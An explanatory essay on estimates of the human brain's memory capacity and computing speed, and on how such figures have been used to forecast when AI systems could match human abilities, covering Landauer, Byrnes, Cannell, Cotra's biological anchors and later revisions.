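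Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, quote these passages to support restricting AI hardware for safety. They treat 10⁷ bits as Turing's estimate of what the game requires, but he only claimed that engineers could build a store of that size. They propose a limit of 10 gigabytes to prevent a machine from storing a compressed copy of English Wikipedia, which took up about 12 gigabytes.

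John von Neumann's figure, published in 1958, is far higher than any of these:

10¹⁰ neurons × 14 bits per second × 2 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ bits

The last factor is a lifetime of about 60 years. Von Neumann assumed that the brain never forgets anything, so it must have room for every signal that passes through it. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) called the resulting estimate almost certainly too high. There is little reason to accept the assumption, since most people can't remember what was on the table at breakfast a week ago.

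Most later estimates based on the brain's hardware count synapses. Moravec supposed that each of 10¹⁴ synapses can hold one byte, which gives 10¹⁴ bytes, or 8 × 10¹⁴ bits. He noticed that this matched his estimate of the brain's speed, 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Computers have usually had about one byte of memory for each instruction they can carry out per second, so they can go through their whole memory in about a second, and brains seemed to have the same ratio. But the match depends on his guess that each synapse holds one byte.

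In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated how many bits a synapse stores from measurements rather than a guess. They reconstructed a piece of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory, from electron microscope images, and looked for places where one axon formed two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses had received the same signals on both sides, so they should be equally strong, and any difference in size shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strength. The differences were small compared with the whole range of sizes. The team concluded that synapses have about 26 distinguishable sizes, which gives log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits per synapse.

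Later measurements were lower. In 2018, Cailey Bromer and colleagues found 2.7 bits per synapse in another part of the hippocampus, rising to 3.7 after strong stimulation. In 2024, Mohammad Samavat and colleagues applied a different statistical method to the region Bartol had studied and got between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. For 10¹⁴ synapses, the range from 2.7 to 4.7 bits changes the total by less than a factor of two. All of these results come from small pieces of rat brain and assume that a synapse's size is a good guide to its strength. They also measure how many states a synapse can be in, and the brain may not use every state for memory.

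### What people retain

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research (not the physicist Rolf Landauer), estimated the information in an adult's long-term memory from measurements of what people remember rather than from the brain's hardware. He used several methods and got results around 10⁹ bits.

Landauer's main method treats memory as a channel that carries information from the past to the future. According to Merkle's summary, he collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music or nonsense syllables, and took a test minutes or days later. The tests often used true/false or multiple-choice questions, which even a vague memory can help answer. In many experiments, a second group took the same test without having seen or heard the material, and Landauer counted only the difference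 between the groups. He then divided the amount of information retained by the time spent learning it.

Picture experiments show how a test score becomes a number of bits. In one that Standing describes, people saw 612 pictures for about six seconds each. They then had to choose between an old picture and a new one, and were right 98 percent of the time. Suppose that memory stores each picture as a random code of b bits. A new picture will seem familiar only if its code happens to match one of the 612 stored codes, which has a probability of about 612/2ᵇ. The person then has to guess and will be wrong half the time:

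½ × 612/2ᵇ = 0.02, so 2ᵇ ≈ 15,000 and b ≈ 14 bits

Fourteen bits in six seconds is 2.3 bits per second. In *Perception and memory for pictures*, Standing, Conezio and Haber showed people 2,560 photographs for 10 seconds each, and they still answered over 90 percent correctly up to three days later. The same calculation again gives about 14 bits per picture, or 1.4 bits per second.

Merkle reports that Landauer found people learned very nearly two bits per second in every experiment, whatever the material. Over 70 years that is about 4 × 10⁹ bits, or about 3 × 10⁹ if people learn only while awake. Landauer also allowed for forgetting.

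The apparently constant rate partly reflects how long the experimenters chose to show each picture. Standing and colleagues found that they could reduce the viewing time from 10 seconds to one without seriously affecting performance, which raises the rate for pictures to more than ten bits per second. The tests also required little detail, since a person can reject a photograph of a different beach by remembering roughly what the first beach looked like. Fourteen bits per picture is about the least that would explain the scores, and people may retain much more.

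Landauer reached the same order of magnitude by adding up what people know. He estimated how many words Stanford students had learned and allowed 30 to 50 bits for the sound of each. Mollica and Piantadosi have since applied this method to a whole language in *Humans store ∼ 1.5 megabytes during language acquisition*. The sound of an English word takes about 43 bits if the learner can't predict each sound from earlier ones, but only 16 if the learner can use the previous three. They settled on 10 bits per word for 40,000 words and idioms.

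Word meanings take far more bits. Mollica and Piantadosi treated each meaning as a small region in a 300-dimensional space, and learning a word as finding its region. At about one bit per dimension, the vocabulary takes 12 million bits. Grammar needs only about 700. They put the total for a language at 12.5 million bits, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 41 million. A child would have to learn about 1,900 bits a day for 18 years to reach that total. If both this estimate and the estimate of total memory are right, knowing a language takes up about 1 percent of a person's memory.

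Neither estimate covers everything. Merkle pointed out that Landauer hadn't measured how much people store when they learn to ride a bicycle, and that he left out working memory. Lawrence Hunter's *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988) criticised the figure, and Landauer replied that he had estimated how much people remember, not their underlying capacities. A machine with enough storage may still be far too slow, so it doesn't follow that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than already existed in 1988, as Merkle concluded.

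### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measured how much information people express through their actions per second, rather than how much they remember. For example, a good typist copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or about ten keystrokes per second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so a random keystroke would carry five or six bits. But English text is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits per second.

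For other tasks, Zheng collected studies of reading, typing, Tetris and competitive video games and used information theory to convert measures such as reaction times into bits, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. Scientific American reports rates of about five to 20 bits per second, averaging roughly ten, and adds that everything a person learns in a lifetime would fit comfortably on a small thumb drive. Ten bits per second for 16 hours a day over 80 years comes to 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about two gigabytes, roughly ten times Landauer's figure.

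Music may be an exception. In a Physics Forums discussion, *Scientists Calculate the Speed of Thought*, a pianist objected that a Mendelssohn sonata often requires 42 notes per second, in six chords of seven notes. At about ten bytes per note in the usual computer format for recording a performance, this would be over 3,000 bits per second. Like counting the keys on the keyboard, that overstates the information, because many of the notes follow familiar patterns, as the pianist acknowledged. But even one bit of surprise per note would make 42 bits per second, four times the average.

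Calculating the information rate of speech also requires deciding how much the listener already knows. *One Minute Every Moment* gives the rate as about 39 bits per second, but that figure comes from researchers who predicted each syllable only from the one before. A listener who follows the conversation can predict much more and so receives fewer bits.

The lifetime total is also only indirect evidence about storage. A typist may remember almost nothing of the manuscript, while someone who watches a film without any measurable behaviour may remember the plot for years. Still, it is hard to see how people could retain 10¹⁴ bits, or about 60,000 bits per waking second over a lifetime, without ever showing it in their behaviour.

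### Why there are so many synapses

Mahoney had noticed the mismatch in April 2008, on an AGI mailing list. One bit for each of 10¹⁵ synapses is a million times Landauer's estimate of 10⁹ bits. With 10¹⁴ synapses and Bartol's 4.7 bits per synapse, the ratio is still about half a million.

Mahoney's explanation was that slow neurons have to work in parallel, so the brain duplicates things that a computer could store once. For example, the early stages of vision apply almost the same filter at every point of the image. A program can store one small filter and slide it across the image, but the brain needs a separate set of synapses for each point. He also thought that representing a smoothly varying signal accurately takes many neurons, for example when controlling the hand.

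Another member, Steve Richfield, had tested the last idea with the neurobiologist William Calvin. They threw pebbles at a target while one blocked the other's arm at various points, and their aim hardly suffered. Richfield concluded that groups of neurons track a movement and correct it as it happens, so the brain doesn't need great numbers of cells to get the movement right at the start.

Richfield's simpler explanation for the surplus of synapses was that most of them do nothing. Laboratory researchers had told him they might have to examine about 200 synapses to find one with any effect, but they wouldn't publish the number because they couldn't prove what a tiny electrode was touching. He admitted he had no written evidence. He also told Mahoney that 90 percent of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons were really glia, which modern cell counts contradict, so his other figures deserve some caution.

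Steven Byrnes thinks that counting synapses overstates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000. He has suggested that synapses work in groups. In one model of the cortex, a dendrite responds only when about ten neighbouring synapses are active together, so one useful connection takes about ten synapses. Neurons in the cortex also form narrow columns of about 100 cells, and several columns may do the same job.

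| Proposed explanation | Reduction in the gap | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most synapses have no effect | 200 times | Unpublished remarks, via Richfield |
| Vision repeats the same filters | 1.2 times at most | The visual cortex is 18 percent of the cortex |
| Ten synapses make one connection | 10 times | A model of dendrites |
| Neighbouring columns work together | 10 to 100 times | Byrnes's guess |

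Multiplied together, these factors would account for nearly all of the gap. But the large ones are guesses or hearsay, and the explanations may overlap. For instance, if only one synapse in 200 works, ten working neighbours will be hard to find. Mahoney's example of vision explains almost none of the gap by itself, since removing the entire visual cortex would cut the number of cortical synapses by only about a fifth.

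Counting the brain's wiring makes the gap larger. Richfield objected to allowing one bit per synapse because a program must also record which neurons each synapse connects. In the brain, the axon's position already holds that information. A computer needs up to 37 bits to record each connection, several times what it needs for the synapse's strength. If people also learn partly by forming new connections, the brain's physical capacity is higher than measurements of synapse size suggest.

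Richfield's remaining objection doesn't depend on his numbers, and it is probably the most useful part of the exchange. Landauer measured the memories people end up with, but a brain also needs capacity for deciding what to remember. A child who hears a new word may have to keep several possible meanings in mind until later examples rule most of them out. A test of the adult's vocabulary counts only the meaning that remains. Landauer had the related idea that people can recall facts so flexibly because their brains have much more capacity than the facts require.

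### What language models store

Mahoney also thought a machine would need more than 10⁹ bits. He worked on text compression, which depends on predicting what comes next, and he guessed that a program would need at least 10¹² bits to model a gigabyte of text, about as much as a person encounters in a lifetime. He estimated that it would have to run at about 10¹³ operations per second.

GPT-3, which OpenAI published 12 years later, came close to both figures. It has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that correspond roughly to synaptic weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 2.8 × 10¹² bits. The model uses about two FLOPs per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so 10¹³ FLOP/s would produce almost 30 tokens per second, much faster than people talk. Much smaller models have since outperformed GPT-3, so it doesn't show that 10¹² bits are necessary.

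A parameter's 16 bits, like a synapse's 4.7, are a physical capacity, and models have stored much less than that in experiments. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies, so that they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. The models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared a thousand times in training, and about one bit when it appeared a hundred times. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to use as shortcuts, and found that they stored about 3.6 bits per parameter.

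A language model's physical capacity is therefore roughly four to eight times what it can store, while the brain's is half a million times what Landauer found people remember. The usual inefficiency of neural networks can explain only a small part of the brain's gap between capacity and memory.

The estimates imply very different model sizes for a human-level system. At two bits per parameter, Landauer's 10⁹ bits would fit in 500 million parameters, which is small enough for a phone. Storing 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, the capacity of the brain's synapses by Bartol's measurement, would take over a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-3 has.

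### Whether a gaming card is enough

In 2023, Byrnes combined low estimates of storage and speed to argue that a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, could probably run an AGI as capable as von Neumann at human speed. He gave this a probability of 75 percent. He gave a probability of 85 percent that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better. Both estimates are for an AGI that people have already spent a few years making more efficient, and they exclude the computation needed to train it.

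If he is right, governments can't control who runs human-level AI by monitoring data centers, since individuals already own most of these cards. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that AGI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, over 3,000 times the card's 8.3 × 10¹³, even though the forecasters used a less demanding definition of AGI.

To estimate the computing speed needed, Byrnes started from Carlsmith's count of signals at synapses. He took 10¹⁴ synapses instead of up to 10¹⁵, because the higher number comes from treating every neuron like a large cortical cell, and he allowed one FLOP per signal instead of up to 100. That gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He thought the requirement might be another hundred times lower if programmers understood the brain's methods and wrote them for a chip without simulating neurons.

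He gave no calculation for the factor of a hundred, but in December 2025 he illustrated it with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Imitating the console almost perfectly took a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, but in the 1990s less exact programs had run the games well on 25-megahertz PCs. A looser standard can therefore greatly reduce the computing needed. But the programmers could see whether a game worked, and nobody yet knows which parts of the brain's activity an imitation would have to reproduce.

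Byrnes based his storage estimate on GPT-3. He guessed that it would compress to 100 gigabytes, and that it contains 100 times as much knowledge as any person has about topics such as vocabulary, celebrities and insects. A person's knowledge of these topics would then take one gigabyte. He assigned that gigabyte to about a tenth of the cortex, which gives 10 gigabytes, or roughly 10¹¹ bits, for the whole cortex. The measurements of bits per parameter support the first guess, since they put GPT-3's capacity at 44 to 79 gigabytes, but the guess about how much more GPT-3 contains than a person knows is much harder to check.

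Ten gigabytes would mean storing 100 bits per second for 25 years, so Byrnes's estimate is generous compared with Landauer's two bits per second or Zheng and Meister's ten. One commenter still objected that Byrnes had assumed his conclusion, because comparing people with GPT-3 gives the right answer only if GPT-3 already holds everything that human-level language ability requires. Byrnes answered that people's advantage over GPT-3 is in working out how to do unfamiliar things, which he attributes to better learning methods rather than more stored information.

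Jake Cannell accepted that the brain handles about 10¹⁴ signals per second but objected that graphics cards are bad at this kind of work. Most pairs of neurons aren't connected, and most neurons are silent at any moment, but graphics cards reach full speed only when they multiply complete tables of numbers. To run the brain's network that way, they would have to fill in the missing connections with zeros and process all 10¹⁵ entries 100 times per second. That takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 1,200 cards.

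Memory bandwidth is a problem too. A card serving many users can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them, but a card running a single mind has to fetch about one byte for every operation. Each card can read 10¹² bytes per second, so Cannell calculated that 10¹⁴ operations per second would take 100 cards. Each card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so storing a byte for each synapse would take more than 4,000 cards.

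Byrnes replied that an AGI would only have to store the information held in the synapses, not the synapses themselves. The card could read 10 gigabytes 100 times per second, though it might not need to read all of it that often. People often fail to recall something until a hint reminds them, which suggests that most memories are unused at any given time.

Cannell didn't think that the brain's knowledge could be compressed so far without requiring more computation. Efficient programs often use more memory to reduce computation, and he believed that the brain's large, sparse network does the same. Byrnes tested this idea by comparing the brain with GPT-3. He assumed that about a tenth of the cortex does work similar to GPT-3's and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds. If the whole cortex performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that tenth uses 3 × 10¹² FLOPs per thought, ten times his estimate for two passes through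 GPT-3. He argued that the brain should use less computation than GPT-3 if its extra storage saved work.

With Cannell's figures, the two are roughly equal. The comparison can't settle much, because nobody knows whether two passes through GPT-3 are worth one human thought. Cannell also thought that the brain's larger network lets it learn language from perhaps a hundredth of the text. Byrnes attributed most of that advantage to better learning methods. Their main disagreement is therefore whether a small network could learn from as little experience as a person does, and nobody can tell from existing systems.

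In June 2024, Byrnes published corrections that brought him somewhat closer to Cannell's position. He allowed for 100 gigabytes instead of 10, and he accepted that the brain may use much of its capacity to track a huge number of unlikely hypotheses, as Richfield's point about unfinished work would suggest. He kept his probabilities, saying he had already left room for errors of this size. But 100 gigabytes don't fit in the card's memory, so the PC would have to keep most of the information elsewhere and fetch it when needed. This makes the argument depend more on most memories being dormant.

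The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, thinks learning also requires much more arithmetic. He estimates 1,000 FLOPs per second for each synapse, while Byrnes estimates one, because slow chemical processes that don't affect a neuron's immediate response may still control how its synapses change. Dalrymple's estimate would be much lower for a system that had stopped learning, but Byrnes can't use that lower figure because he believes a real AGI must keep learning while it works. Byrnes replies that learning probably accounts for less than 1 percent of the brain's signals. If Dalrymple is right, 10¹⁴ synapses need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and one gaming card is about 1,200 times too slow.

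## From running a human-level system to training one

Byrnes's argument about the gaming card, like most of the estimates so far, covers only running an AGI that already exists. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, a machine that fast can run the right program, but someone still has to find it. A researcher might work it out with pencil and paper, but a neural network might need a billion times as many operations to learn a task as to do it once, as ResNet-152 did.

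The simplest way to estimate training computation is to treat growing up as the training. A person of about 30 has lived for roughly 10⁹ seconds:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

At its peak speed, Meta's Prometheus would do that much computation in about eleven minutes. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, 10¹³ FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10²² FLOP, which would take Prometheus seven seconds. At the high end, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 18 hours.

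This calculation assumes that a machine learns as much from each operation as a child does, starts with whatever a newborn's brain already has, and gets equally useful experience. If the machine falls short on any of these, the figure would have to be larger. The best-known attempt to estimate how much larger came in 2020.

### Cotra's six comparisons

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked in a draft report when an AI project could afford to train a "transformative" model. She meant a model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, she took the brain as proof that some amount of training produces general intelligence, and considered six ways to decide what counts as the brain's training, which she called biological anchors.

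The lifetime anchor uses the first 32 years of a person's life. Cotra's starting figure was about 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the simple product above. Both use the same number of seconds, so the difference must come from a higher assumed speed or an allowance for inefficient machines. She then raised the median to 10²⁸, partly because the things people build are rarely as efficient as nature. A lower figure would also have implied that a training run the size of AlphaStar's was quite likely to produce a transformative model, though AlphaStar only learned to play the video game StarCraft.

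The evolution anchor estimates the total computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with roughly the computing power of a nematode worm, and got a median of 10⁴¹ FLOP. Over 500 million years, that is about 6,000 FLOP/s per animal, or 20 FLOP/s per neuron if each animal had 302 neurons, like *C. elegans*.

Three of the other anchors start from the way neural networks learn. They assume that a transformative model does about as many operations per "subjective second" as a brain does per second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second, which for text is three or four words. The training total is then:

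FLOP per subjective second × number of examples × subjective seconds per example

The number of examples depends on the number of parameters, which Cotra estimated from the ratio of parameters to operations in existing networks. The last factor is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, the horizon may be the length of the sentence. For one that learns to manage long projects, it could be months.

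A reader commenting on Cotra's later post, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gives the report's median as 22 trillion examples. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per subjective second and one second per example, training would take 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The model would get 700,000 years of experience, or about 22,000 human lifetimes, so most of the increase over the simple product comes from the number of examples that neural networks need. If each example took 10⁹ seconds, the total would be 2 × 10³⁷ FLOP. Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values, and her medians are higher than these totals.

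The genome anchor also uses the brain's speed, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution adjusted the genome much as training adjusts parameters. Natural selection takes years to test a genome, so each training example is very long.

| Anchor | Horizon | Median FLOP | In lifetimes of 10²⁴ FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
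| Lifetime | not applicable | 10²⁸ | 10⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 10⁸ | 15% |
| Genome | years | 10³³ | 10⁹ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 30% |
| Neural network, long | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 10¹³ | 20% |
| Evolution | not applicable | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁷ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that all six figures are much too low. She set the weights by her own judgement. She named the horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty. It spans nine orders of magnitude, whereas Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed spans four. Even an exact measurement of the brain's speed would therefore have narrowed her forecast only slightly.

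The economist David Roodman proposed combining the anchors instead of averaging them. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* describes learning as happening at two levels. One training run adjusts a network's parameters, as growing up does for a brain, while an outer search over designs decides what kind of network to train. Evolution did the outer search for brains, and AI researchers do it for machines. The total computation is the computation for one run multiplied by the number of runs. If researchers had to try a thousand designs at 10²⁴ FLOP each, they would need 10²⁷ FLOP.

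### Turning a total into a date

To estimate when these amounts would become affordable, Cotra extended three trends. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold and levelled off. She also expected spending on the largest training runs to double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. Together, these trends would make about 2.5 times as much training affordable each year.

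The date when developers could train such a system depends heavily on how fast training compute grows. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 10¹¹ times as much. By a rough calculation, if training compute grew 2.5-fold each year from 2020, it would reach that level in 28 years, around 2048. If it grew 12-fold each year, it would take only ten years.

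Cotra's full model is more elaborate but gives a similar date. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that it gives a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in 2021, arguing that brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses doesn't constrain when AGI will arrive. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which computers can draw 20 watts. We can see that such a prediction would be silly because we know something about how brains and chips use energy. We know much less about how either turns computation into intelligence, and Yudkowsky thought comparing their operations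 seems reasonable only because of this ignorance.

In his account, the date AGI arrives depends on the computation available, on what people know about building minds, and on how much computation they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available computation. In 1988, Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second, his estimate at the time for the brain, by about 2010, and that AI as capable as people would follow. Hardware that fast was available in 2008.

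Yudkowsky also thought that such estimates tend to be too high. People mostly gain knowledge rather than lose it, so the computation needed for the most efficient known way to build a mind keeps falling. He argued that only someone with no idea how minds work would need to repeat evolution, and that almost any progress makes the amount of computation this would take irrelevant. He didn't think a steady rate of improvement could capture the effect of such progress. By Cotra's rate, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computation AlphaGo used a decade later, even though researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers.

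Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he used the figures to set bounds rather than pinpoint a date. He argued that by the time a project can afford to train a brain-sized model by brute force, somebody will probably have built transformative AI, either that way or more cheaply. A new method would bring the date forward, so the brute-force date is a "soft upper bound". He also wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that on Cotra's trends even the most demanding anchors would probably become affordable this century.

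Cotra agreed that unforeseen methods made her probabilities too low, especially for later dates, but she expected problems with data, testing or regulation to cause delays in the near term. She therefore treated her median as a rough central estimate.

Karnofsky's bound holds only if the brute-force method works. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT model scaled up to Cotra's brain-sized figure would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4, which didn't exist yet. Karnofsky thought that something fairly similar to GPT would probably succeed, given decades of further innovation. Measuring neurons can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about machine learning.

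They also disagreed about the record of past forecasts. Yudkowsky cited the writer Charles Platt's half-joking law that AI is always 30 years away, and Cotra's 2020 report gave the same forecast. Karnofsky replied that his own median was 40 years, and that Moravec's prediction looks impressive if transformative AI arrives within a few decades of 2010. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the calculation is sound.

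Karnofsky's reading seems the better way to use the figures, but it limits what a researcher can conclude from them. An upper bound can show that hardware will probably be adequate by a certain date, but not that today's hardware is inadequate, because a method that needs less computation may already be possible.

### How the forecast has held up

Cotra revised her forecast within two years. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she gave transformative AI a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050.

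Her main reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. She had originally pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science, but by 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times as fast would reduce that to one year. She had also expected a transformative model to have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which might require long training horizons. A model that only writes and tests machine-learning code could probably manage without that ability, so training with short horizons, which needs less computation, looked more plausible. These changes did not come from a new estimate of how much computation the brain performs.

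That year, the Chinchilla study of language models exposed a problem with taking a model's size from the brain. Cotra had assumed that a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples, but the study found that it should get ten times as many. For a model of fixed size, that means more training and a later date. But the same finding helps developers reach a given level of performance with less computation, which should make the date earlier. One commenter suggested that brains are probably larger than machines need to be, because a brain can't double its experience without living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast. A much smaller network could then match a brain if it had plentiful data.

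Tom Davidson built a successor to Cotra's model in 2023 that included the help AI would give to AI research. It predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. In 2025, John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* checked the model against Epoch AI's figures for effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Effective compute had grown about 12-fold a year, while the model assumed 2.5-fold. Correcting this moved full automation to late 2034.

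Crox also changed the amount of computation required. He guessed that the systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and estimated their effective compute at 10²⁷ FLOP. Davidson had assumed that going from 1 to 100 percent automation takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. Full automation would then need about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP instead of Davidson's 10³⁶. With both changes, the date moved to around 2030. Crox admitted that the 2.5 percent is hard to support with data. He used existing AI systems as the reference point instead of the brain, and other forecasters have done the same. The model behind *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) bases the effective compute required on the length of the programming tasks that AI systems can complete.

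Scott Alexander reviewed the original forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). He found that Cotra had been close on spending and hardware prices but had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, when the measured rate was about 200 percent. The choice of anchors mattered much less. He wrote that keeping only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates.

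Alexander judged that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI before 2050, but that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected hadn't appeared. Larger models trained in much the same way had continued to improve. AGI didn't exist when Alexander wrote, so he was comparing Cotra's date with what informed people believed in 2026. The corrected model's date of 2030 agrees with those beliefs, which could also be wrong.

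Cotra's horizon is the amount of data needed to judge a change during training, not the length of the tasks the finished model can do, so one of Alexander's arguments against the short-horizon anchor doesn't work. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take people. By early 2026 that length had grown from seconds to hours and was approaching a day. Alexander concluded that the short-horizon anchor was ruled out, since systems could already do tasks lasting seconds and weren't yet AGI. But language models get most of their training by predicting the next token, with almost immediate feedback, and they can still do work that takes a person hours. If anything, that favours short horizons.

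### Capability as total learning computation

Jake Cannell took the lifetime calculation further in 2022 and applied it to animals and AI programs alike. He proposed that the capability of a well-designed system is roughly proportional to the computation it has spent on learning, which is its operations per second multiplied by its training time. The rule assumes a sensible balance between the size of the network and the amount of data. These are some of his estimates:

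| System | Operations spent on learning |
| --- | --- |
| *C. elegans* | 10¹¹ |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet (image recognition, 2012) | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| VPT (plays Minecraft, 2022) | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human language areas | 10²⁴ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

The human figure implies 10¹⁶ operations per second over 10⁹ seconds, ten times the rate Cannell defended in his essay on the brain's efficiency. He predicted from the growth in training runs that AI would become as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, and he put the chance of AGI by 2032 at about 75 percent.

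The animals are in a plausible order, and so are the AI programs that do similar things. Comparing the two groups is much harder. Cannell placed VPT between a cat and a raven, but VPT can only play Minecraft, and he had no test that all three could take. Some animals also need special explanations. Long-finned pilot whales have about twice as many neurons in the cortex as people do, and Cannell suggested that they aren't as intelligent because they mature sooner and there is less to learn in the open ocean. Both reasons may be correct, but if the richness of experience matters, the total number of operations doesn't predict capability by itself.

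Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, is a stronger test of the rule. Epoch AI estimates that it was the first model in its records to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, over ten times Cannell's figure for a human. It could not do everything a person can. Cannell had called learning computation only a constraint on capability and said that new algorithms might be needed. With that allowance, the rule is compatible with Grok-3, but it can't be used to predict when enough computation will produce human-level AI.

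### A brain estimate used against AGI

High brain estimates can support the opposite conclusion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, 100,000 to a million times Carlsmith's central figure. They used this range to estimate the chance that an AGI could do a person's work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They gave 80 percent odds that an AGI would need computation within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. They judged the hardware of 2023 to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and expected it to improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years. From these figures, they estimated a 16 percent chance of meeting the cost target.

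At 16-bit precision, each human-equivalent worker would need about 100,000 H100s at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but only one at Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which would make cost a much smaller obstacle. But meeting the cost target is only one of ten steps whose probabilities Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied to get 0.4 percent. If that step were certain and the other nine probabilities stayed the same, the result would be 2.5 percent. Most of their pessimism comes from other steps, such as building enough chips and robots and avoiding war and regulation.

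One of those steps is that AGIs would learn faster than people. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave this only a 40 percent chance, because people learn many skills over years by acting and seeing what happens. Prometheus could perform a lifetime's operations in minutes, but a robot that has to try things in the physical world can't get 30 years of feedback in that time. Developers would need good simulations, or many robots learning in parallel and sharing the results.

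### What existing systems use

Existing AI systems can be compared with the simple figure of 10²⁴ FLOP per lifetime.

| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Human lifetimes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | over 10²⁶ | over 100 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 500 |

The last column depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computation. Grok 4's training used as much computation as a brain would in five 30-year lifetimes at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or in about six days at 10²¹ FLOP/s. Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030.

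Running a model takes little computation by comparison. Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion parameters for each token. At two FLOPs per parameter, that is about 10¹¹ FLOPs per token, or 10¹³ FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second, which is the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Reading or writing at a person's pace takes even less. Cotra equates a subjective second of text with about five tokens, which take 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, or 2,000 times less than a brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use in that second.

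Current models therefore tend to use far more computation than a brain for training and far less for running. This suits their developers, who pay to train a model once but pay to run it every time someone uses it. It also fits the suggestion that brains are large because they can't get more experience. For her neural-network anchors, Cotra assumed that transformative models would need as much computation per subjective second as brains, but so far developers have had good reasons to build much smaller models.

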